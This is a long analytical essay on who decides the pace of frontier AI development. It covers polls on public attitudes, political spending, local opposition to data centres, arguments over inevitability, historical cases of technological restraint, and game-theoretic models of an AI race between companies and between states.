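The parties may have moved apart on whether AI is advancing too fast. In the YouGov poll, Republicans were only five points less likely than Democrats to say it was. In September, AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said so, a gap of 22 points. By then Trump had spent weeks arguing against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. The polls used different questions, though, so this is only a guess.

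### How the question changes the answer

An AIPI poll in June 2026 showed how much support for a policy depends on the alternative. AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies, two at a time: no regulation of AI systems, "guardrails" that would oblige developers to build in safety measures, and a ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems until research had proved it safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) records that the ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 but lost to guardrails by 66 to 21, so campaigners on either side of a ban can truthfully quote the poll. The answers are consistent if most voters rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. None of the options mentions speed, and guardrails would slow developers only by the time the safety work takes.

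Poll answers also depend on how the question presents China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That question presented China as a reason for speed. In 2024 Public First, a British research firm, presented China taking the lead as a consequence of caution, and 43 per cent of UK adults chose responsible development while 39 per cent chose the technological frontier. Sponsors can use this effect. The American industry association TechNet paid for the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), in which 69 per cent of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster.

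In a September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people wanted AI to slow down but not stop, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Many Americans therefore seem to want two things that are hard to combine, though both would be possible if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead.

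It is also unclear what people have in mind when they call AI too fast. When Pew asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, the most common answers were chatbots, at 29 per cent, and robots and science fiction, at 8 per cent. Fewer than one in 200 people named AI agents. Most respondents were probably judging the chatbots, fake pictures and job cuts they encounter or hear about, rather than how long a task an unreleased model can finish. If developers paused training but employers kept installing today's models just as quickly, many of these people might still call AI too fast.

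### Britain, Australia and China

Britons are about as likely as Americans to say AI is moving too fast, and in *UK Compass* 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control it. Answers to a broader question were more mixed. ONS (2026), the British government's statistics office, found in June that 38 per cent of adults in Great Britain saw more risks than benefits in AI, 13 per cent saw more benefits than risks, and 43 per cent thought they were equal. In Australia, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that almost two thirds thought AI was moving too fast, though the campaign wants regulation and chose the questions.

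These are all rich, English-speaking countries. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 44-point gap.

### Votes and campaign money

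*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) includes an Associated Press interview with Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. He could vote in the November midterms, but that was an imprecise way to express a view on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of it. The Democrats won Congress, but nobody has shown that AI decided the result, and their win has not yet changed any federal rule on the pace of AI.

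The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman of OpenAI, began with more than $100 million to support candidates who want light national rules in place of strict state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more safeguards. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, projected spending of about $10.8 billion on the midterms, so $100 million is about 1 per cent of the total. That money has more influence in a primary where few people vote. It may also discourage legislators from sponsoring AI bills, an effect that would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

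Smaller elections have been more closely connected to AI's inputs, such as electricity. In November 2025, Georgia voters elected Democrats to replace two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity companies. The campaign was about rising bills, and data centres were a major issue. The commission can decide which power stations a utility may build to supply data centres and who pays for them, but it cannot limit training runs.

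### Opposition to data centres

People have had the most success in slowing AI where it needs land and electricity near their homes. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed. Together, these projects are worth less than a quarter of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

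Delayed projects often reappear elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data centre, and the builder went ahead with plans outside the city. Microsoft withdrew a proposal in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn and looked for another site in the region.

The pause on grid approvals in Texas could have a much larger effect than any town's refusal. Texas runs most of its own grid and is one of the biggest markets for data centres, so a pause there can affect many projects at once. Builders can still move to other states or generate their own power from gas, though both take time and money. As far as is publicly known, no developer has blamed the Texas pause for a late model. This is unsurprising, because most models now in training run in data centres that were connected long ago.

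The growth rate of compute gives a rough idea of how much refusals could achieve. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year and refusals cost it a tenth of its planned capacity, it falls behind by

ln(1 / 0.9) / ln 5 = 0.065 years, or about 24 days.

Losing half the capacity would cause a delay of about five months. Local opposition would therefore have to be very widespread to change the pace much, unless each new site took builders longer than the last.

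Most opponents are not trying to slow AI research. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses. A company can address the first two concerns by paying for its own power. After the election, Trump advised communities to charge the companies and let them build, which would satisfy many opponents without slowing AI.

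### Customers, workers and citizens' assemblies

Consumers have mostly increased their use of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though the 2024 question was slightly different. Among non-users, 60 per cent cited lack of interest as a major reason and 54 per cent cited worry about their personal information. Even a large consumer boycott would hardly affect some developers. Only 6 per cent of adults used Anthropic's Claude in February, and most of the company's revenue comes from businesses.

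Customers have had some influence on the direction of AI. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in late February, just as the government was cutting ties with Anthropic, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI then added explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its contract. The episode did not reduce the money going into frontier AI.

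Workers have also won limits on the use of AI. In 2023 American film and television writers struck for 148 days. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios may not require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. Actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. Such contracts can reduce demand for AI in one industry, but most industries have no union this powerful. The developers' own employees could affect training most directly by bargaining, but in their July letter they asked the government for help and set no conditions for their employers.

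Citizens' assemblies give a small, randomly chosen group time to hear experts and discuss a question before making recommendations. In early 2024, during its presidency of the EU's Council, Belgium convened 60 people to discuss AI, and they gave their advice to politicians. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The exercise affected how that model behaved but did not affect when Anthropic trained the next one.

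A citizens' assembly can have more influence if someone has to act on its advice. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, a parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, and voters approved the necessary constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. No government or developer is known to have promised that an assembly's view would affect the pace of frontier AI.

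### The argument for public authority

The weakness of these routes matters mainly if the pace of AI is not a private business decision. Those who think it is not argue that frontier AI exposes people to serious risks that they did not choose and cannot avoid by declining to use it. On their view, anyone who imposes such a risk needs either the consent of those exposed or permission from an authority that answers to them. Chief executives have neither, and answer instead to boards, founders and shareholders.

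The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, made the same point about powerful AI: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Yet it asked the laboratories themselves to pause, and called on governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not do so quickly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter, proposed making public support a condition for development. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely.

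The statement did not define buy-in, and polls cannot settle whether it exists. If a ban can attract 63 per cent or 21 per cent of the same voters, a government could find a survey showing almost any level of support. A legislative vote or a referendum would give a definite answer, though the result would still depend on the proposal's wording.

Consent is also too demanding a standard if it means that everyone must agree, because one objector could then stop an airport or a vaccine programme. Defenders of public authority usually ask only that people have a say in decisions that affect their interests, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. It gives nobody a veto, but it rules out leaving a decision entirely to people who gain from a particular outcome.

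#### Do people know enough?

The public often has a poor grasp of the facts about AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, 12 per cent thought the reverse, and a third were not sure. Most comparisons of the best models, however, favour the United States. People who used chatbots were as likely as others to put China ahead.

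This is a good reason not to hold a referendum on whether a particular training run is safe, but a weaker reason to leave the choice with companies. Few voters understand how to test a drug, so legislatures decide in broad terms how much risk to accept and let an agency judge each case. Voters can reasonably say how much risk they would accept for faster progress, a question of values on which engineers have no special authority. Developers also hold much of the missing information.

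Distrust is a harder problem for anyone who wants governments to decide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but in the Pew survey 67 per cent had little or no confidence that it could do so effectively. A majority favours slower AI, but no single body has majority support to regulate it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should do so, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

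#### Do people want the benefits too?

The all-affected principle covers people who would lose from delay. A patient with an incurable disease has a stake in faster medical research, and her interest counts as much as that of someone who fears a cyberattack. The CBS poll found that most people hope AI will help with medical discoveries, and in the AP-NORC poll about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. Respondents had these hopes when they said AI was advancing too fast, so their answers shouldn't be dismissed as ignorance of the benefits. But pollsters rarely ask how long people would wait for a treatment, or how much economic growth they would give up. The near-tie in Public First's British survey suggests that support for caution can shrink considerably when a question mentions what people would lose by it.

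#### Whose vote?

Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and most of the people a frontier model might harm or help live elsewhere. Those people would have no vote if Congress decided the pace of AI. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. If the Ipsos figures are a guide, a world vote might not favour slowing down.

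Still, an American legislature answers to far more of the people affected than a company's founders do, so this reply does not support private control. It is a reason to give other countries some influence, by treaty or through rules for their own markets, and not to treat a national majority as the final authority. It applies equally to a national majority that wants faster AI, which would also impose its choice on people who had no vote. The argument for public authority holds up fairly well against the claim that companies may decide alone, but it does not support a slower pace or any particular regulator.

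### Do users share responsibility for the pace?

Even if half of American adults use chatbots, they may not want more powerful ones sooner, just as drivers can want a lower speed limit. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of people over 50. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could go on using today's chatbots.

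Customers do contribute, however, because their payments help fund the next model. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, about one part in 280 million of Anthropic's current annual revenue, and the subscriber has no say in how the company spends it. Few users know what the next training run will involve. Many also do not freely choose to use AI. Among employed adults, 38 per cent use chatbots at work, some because their managers expect it, and search engines show AI summaries to people who did not ask for them.

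Individual users therefore deserve little blame for the pace. They may have some responsibility to support better rules when they get the chance, like the responsibility philosophers assign to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Large business customers have much more responsibility. A bank or software company that spends millions of dollars a year on a model can ask to see the safety tests, employ people who understand them, and either write conditions into the contract or buy from a more careful developer.

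## The claim that no one decides because progress is inevitable

Customers, funders, developers and governments tend to blame one another for the pace of AI. Some people in each group go further and say that nobody decides it, because AI would have advanced about as fast whatever anyone did.

The claim comes in two forms. In the strong form, technology develops by its own logic, with each invention making the next one possible, and the people who build it could hardly have done anything else. In the weak form, people do choose, but competition among companies and countries will eventually produce advanced AI no matter who abstains.

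If the strong form were true, nobody would have the control that blame requires, and the only remaining duty would be to help people adapt. The weak form excuses much less, because it leaves open when a capability arrives, what arrives before it, and with which safeguards. A murderer is still to blame even though his victim would have died eventually, because he chose when and how. In the invented Harrow case, somebody would probably have built a model able to attack water plants sooner or later, but the chief executive still chose to release hers on 28 June, after reading the evaluator's finding.

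### Determinists and their critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely outside human choice. The best evidence for it is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Long trends are also evidence for it, such as the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for decades, through recessions and changes of government.

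Such regularity takes a lot of deliberate work, though. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip companies hired those researchers, and from the 1990s the industry wrote joint roadmaps. The steady rise of the Epoch index likewise depends on someone ordering about five times as much compute each year.

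Most historians and sociologists who study inventions in detail reject technological determinism, because they find rival designs, dead ends and arguments. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People also decide whether to develop the technology in the first place. Others object on political grounds, since voters have nothing to decide if a technology is unavoidable. Dotson (2015) treats the antidemocratic slant of determinism as well established.

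Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that whether technological progress is inevitable depends on the scale at which one looks. At a small scale, people hesitate and make choices. Over centuries, societies that turn down a useful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so military and economic competition limits history to a few paths. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted that technology only makes new choices possible, but said that competition forces people to take them.

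Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan kept largely to itself for about two centuries. In 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon, and within decades Japan was learning all the Western industrial techniques it could. Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese forgot the technology, since historians such as David Howell have found that there were many guns in the countryside throughout the period. But even his version supports only the weak form of the claim, because competition took about two hundred years to force Japan to change.

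### How much the weak form leaves open

AI breakthroughs will not be delayed by two centuries. Dafoe thinks they happen within a limited window of time. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before the method had much effect, because compute cost too much. Once compute is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment until somebody succeeds.

A rough calculation gives the width of the window for a frontier model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train this year, the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, and a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year. The cost then falls 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3), and it reaches $10 million, which a group of universities could raise, after

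ln(100) / ln(3.9) = 3.4 years.

If every large company declined to build the model, someone else could still build it about three and a half years later. It would probably take longer, because much of the gain in efficiency comes from the large companies' experiments. The weak form of the claim, that the model will be built eventually, may therefore be true, but the delay would be nearly as long as the time from GPT-4's release to the end of 2026.

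People may also be able to choose the order in which technologies are developed. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have had ready before cars became common. He doubts that this is easy to do on purpose. A planner would have to identify two workable paths, when any company that could reliably identify even one would already be getting rich from it, and then foresee where each leads. These are good reasons to distrust ambitious plans to replace one technology with another, but they matter much less when the danger is already known and the only question is whether to build the protection first. Anthropic made that kind of choice in November, when it said it would work on securing its model weights before pretraining its next model.

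### How belief in inevitability helps to make it true

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Some participants think AGI will probably transform society, and others are certain it will. To be certain, one would have to know that machines can be intelligent, that people could recognise that intelligence, that history will keep following its old patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini argue that none of these is a technical question with a scientific answer.

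Forecasters who expected unlimited progress and sceptics who expected growth to level off have both been wrong. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90.

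Believing that AGI is inevitable can still help bring it about. A developer convinced that AGI is coming expects whoever builds it first to gain the most, so it spends heavily and resents delay. Its rivals see the spending, take it as a sign that AGI is near, and spend more themselves. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

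They argue for this without measuring it, and belief cannot produce a machine that physics or engineering rules out. But expectations can bring about what they predict, as in Jedlička's example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The comparison is encouraging because bank runs became rare in the United States after the government began insuring deposits in 1934. Depositors no longer had to withdraw their money before others did. Whether anything could give AI developers the same assurance about each other is a question for game theory and for the rules governments might write.

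Governments have encouraged the belief that AI progress is inevitable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe earlier research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach saw a "lock-in" effect, because governments want a return on their investments and must deliver on their promises. Oldenburg and Papyshev also compared three manifestos and concluded that existential-risk campaigners, accelerationists and critics of present-day AI all treat its path as predetermined. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own account of the manifestos, in which the existential-risk campaigners want an international halt or strict limits and the critics of present-day AI defend a community's right to refuse harmful systems.

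Company leaders have also written about AI progress as if it were destined. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Amodei, and finds that both present commercial and technical decisions as a stage of history. Altman, for instance, listed the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and wrote of a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination had always been there. The reading fits Altman better than Amodei, whose nearest equivalent, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", was about humanity's progress towards democracy and the rule of law. Barkett does not test whether the essays persuaded anyone. Both men have since asked the industry to slow down, in September 2026, which would make no sense if they thought no one could choose its speed.

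### What senators said in 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the same belief among legislators. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of about three lines each into recurring themes. Elsewhere she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, so industry supplied between just under half and just over 60 per cent of the witnesses, depending on which total is used.

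One of her three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back in. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and knew that experts had asked for a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen", he said, and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. A gold rush is a competition, so his comparison belongs to the weak form of the claim. It is also an odd reason for a senator to give up, since senators can provide for law enforcement.

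Leach thinks the industry's language shaped how senators understood their job. Her evidence shows that the two groups talked alike, but not who learned from whom. By her numbering, Senator Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing, and Dally, an industry witness, used it in the third. Her study of themes also doesn't show whether the belief that progress is inevitable changed any votes.

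Leach also goes too far in saying that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited its developers' power. Altman suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to obtain licences for advanced models. Congress did not enact it. A politician can evidently believe that AI is unstoppable and still want to control how it arrives. Leach is more convincing when she points out that the industry's case is contradictory, because its representatives called AI inevitable yet warned that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

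### Four technologies that people held back

The strong form implies that restraint should fail wherever a technology is ready. There are several cases in which it did not.

| Technology | Who decided | How long restraint lasted | Why it began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) | Leading biologists, through an open letter | About seven months, July 1974 to February 1975 | Fear of creating dangerous microbes |
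| American supersonic airliners | Congress, against President Nixon's wishes | Since 1971 | Cost, noise, environmental worries |
| Gain-of-function research (here, work that could make certain viruses more dangerous) | The White House, through federal funding | Just over three years, October 2014 to December 2017 | Accidents in government laboratories and earlier bird flu experiments |
| Heritable genome editing (changes to an embryo's DNA that descendants inherit) | National laws and scientific bodies | Still in force, with one known breach, in 2018 | Safety, and objections to altering future generations |

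The biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause certain gene-splicing experiments, and no one is known to have broken the pause. It was short because it had a definite purpose. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California, agreed on the containment each kind of experiment needed, and let most of the work resume. By 1982, bacteria were making human insulin for patients. But the scientists could not stop secret work. At about the time of the pause, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic methods.

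Supporters of an American supersonic airliner warned that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would build theirs anyway. The Senate still refused further money by 51 votes to 46. The other countries did build theirs, but it mattered very little. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them, and the Soviet Tu-144 lasted less than a year in passenger service. No American company has yet put a supersonic airliner into service, though in 2025 Trump ordered an end to the ban on supersonic flight over land.

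The US pause on gain-of-function research applied only to federally funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Officials identified 18 projects, then exempted several. They lifted the pause once they had a procedure for reviewing such proposals. Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, so a government can restrict research again after lifting a restriction.

No rush followed when a scientist broke the rule against starting pregnancies with edited human embryos. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child from the same project followed, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and that none expressly permitted them. Nobody has publicly confirmed a birth outside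 his project, but American start-ups were raising money for embryo editing by 2025, so the restraint may not last.

### How AI differs

AI is easier to hold back than most of these technologies because of its cost. Any well-equipped biology laboratory could splice genes in 1974, but only a few organisations can assemble the money, chips and electricity for a frontier training run. The airliner is the closest parallel, since the project could not survive without its main funder.

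Profit makes AI much harder to hold back than those earlier technologies. Congress ended a project that might never have been profitable for airlines, and the biologists paused before gene-splicing was an industry. By contrast, Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter. No single funder could do to AI what the White House did to virus research, because the largest technology companies pay for their data centres mostly from profits.

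Military use matters most in Dafoe's theory. American and Chinese officials think AI may decide a war, which nobody expected of supersonic airliners or gene-edited children. Of the four cases, Biopreparat is the closest to a military rival, and restraint failed there.

AI development is easier to verify than embryo editing but harder to verify than supersonic flight. Nobody can fly a supersonic airliner in secret, whereas He Jiankui edited embryos in secret and the world found out only afterwards. An outsider can find a large data centre by its size and power supply, but can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers.

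Four cases of successful restraint are enough to refute the claim that nobody can hold back a technology that is ready. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because they aren't a random sample. A fair sample would include attempts that failed at once, such as the six-month AI pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. The cases also don't settle whether restraint was wise. A patient who needed insulin might have objected to the biologists' seven-month pause.

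Seven months would also be a long time in AI, enough for the Epoch index to rise about eight points at the recent rate. The six-week minimum that Anthropic announced in November is about a fifth as long.

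## The claim that stopping is pointless because rivals will go on

Many people who accept that societies can hold back a technology still think no one can risk being the first to hold back AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, describes students who come to understand the argument that AI might kill everyone and then ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, our rivals will.

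The claim that stopping is pointless combines a prediction that rivals would fill the gap with a moral inference that whoever continues therefore does no wrong. A drug dealer may be right that somebody else would take over his corner, but few people think this excuses him. The prediction depends on facts about the rivals, but judging the inference requires a view of what people owe each other when one refusal would change little.

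### A race between two rivals

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each race or pace. If only one races, it gains 10 by getting ahead and the other loses 15 by falling behind. A disaster would hurt both equally, and its probability is 2 per cent if both pace, 7 per cent if one races and 10 per cent if both race. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The table gives A's expected payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

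| What they do | If a disaster costs each 100 | If a disaster costs each 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | −2 | −6 |
| A races, B paces | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 21 = −11 |
| A paces, B races | −15 − 7 = −22 | −15 − 21 = −36 |
| Both race | −10 | −30 |

If the loss from a disaster is 100, A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get −10, when both could have had −2 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 300, each side still does better by racing if the other races, but by pacing if the other paces. This is a trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes. Both sides race or both pace, and once both are pacing, which is the better outcome, neither wants to switch.

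Pacing is the best reply to a pacing rival when

gain from getting ahead < added probability of disaster × cost of disaster.

Here that means 10 < 0.05 × cost, so the cost must exceed 200. If B races, A should pace only if the loss from falling behind, 15, is less than 0.03 × cost, where 0.03 is the risk that a second racer adds. The cost must then exceed 500. Between 200 and 500, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. At a cost of 300, A should pace if it puts that chance above 55 per cent, and at 400, above 23 per cent.

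The condition concerns the risk that racing adds, not the total risk. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, but equally so at any speed, has no reason in this model to slow down. If racing added only half a percentage point of risk, the cost would have to exceed 2,000 before pacing became the better choice. So people who want to race and people who want to pace disagree largely about how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

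A company's choice also depends on how much of the harm from a disaster would fall on its own shareholders. If they would bear only a third of a harm of 300, the company will count it as 100 and will race. Two companies can therefore be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in a country whose citizens would be better off if neither raced.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is best modelled as a problem of trust. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. If China did, the result would be either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which they treat as equally bad in the example. Leaving aside the benefits of success, the United States should then hold back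 if its own project has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending as badly.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled the same contest. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon included what states gain from AI during the race and when they expect it to match people. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

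### How competition wears down precautions

Real competitors rarely choose between full speed and full caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can each take any level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's precaution level is 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards its rivals, so at full enmity it is as bad as a disaster.

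Capabilities are random, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners helps little. Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth its precaution level s times the enmity e. The cost is ε more risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two balance when

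s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take complete precautions. Five teams reduce their precautions to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is complete, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five teams cuts that risk to 20 per cent.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, there is no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. To resolve the trust dilemma, however, A needs to know whether B is pacing, which is different from knowing how good B's models are. The result is therefore a weaker argument against public rankings of models, or against letting rivals inspect each other,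 than it might seem. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder.

The model doesn't allow for anyone stopping, or for a disaster being worse than losing to a hated rival. Both possibilities matter to this argument.

### When a disaster is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that might build superintelligence, each of which can race or pause. A state that races takes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but gives its rival an advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe defeat is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth minus C to both states, where C can be any size. If C is 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it.

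The model has four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause because racing isn't worth the risk. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if the other does. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The table shows the results of the preprint's formulas for the harshest version, assuming moderate uncertainty about who would win.

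| Cost of catastrophe, C | Two equal states | One state with a 73 per cent chance of winning if both act alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Trust | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The hardest case for people who call stopping pointless is the one in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. They are right that the rival goes on, but the leader still does better by pausing. Its chance of winning falls from 73 to 56 per cent, while the risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to under 7. The gain is small, though, and a leader slightly more afraid of defeat would race.

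Pausing is unusually attractive in this model because it removes all danger, and if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. A government that doubts whether extra time would make the technology safe has less reason to pause than the table suggests. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. They leave out domestic politics, treat how bad a catastrophe would be as known, and end the race at the first success. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

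They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and the network of national safety institutes that followed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the trend in Washington is less steady than they suggest. Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in 2026 are perhaps better evidence for their view, though neither leader has accepted any limit on training.

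### Would Chinese developers fill the gap?

The prediction is most plausible for a single American company. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its customers, staff and rented chips would go to competitors a few months behind it, and progress at the frontier would hardly slow. The prediction is less plausible for the United States as a whole, because China is the only other country with developers near the frontier.

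A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work closely. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of about seven months. The second starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, the institute concluded that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

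A rough check supports the 13 months. Effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. If both sides have equally good methods, a sixteenfold advantage is therefore worth

ln(16) / ln(15) = 1.02 years, or about 12 months.

The distillation estimate is much weaker because it rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and nobody can observe how China would have done without American models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, distillation is only part of the benefit of following. A follower can also buy older training data for a fraction of the price, read published research, hire people who know what worked, and steal.

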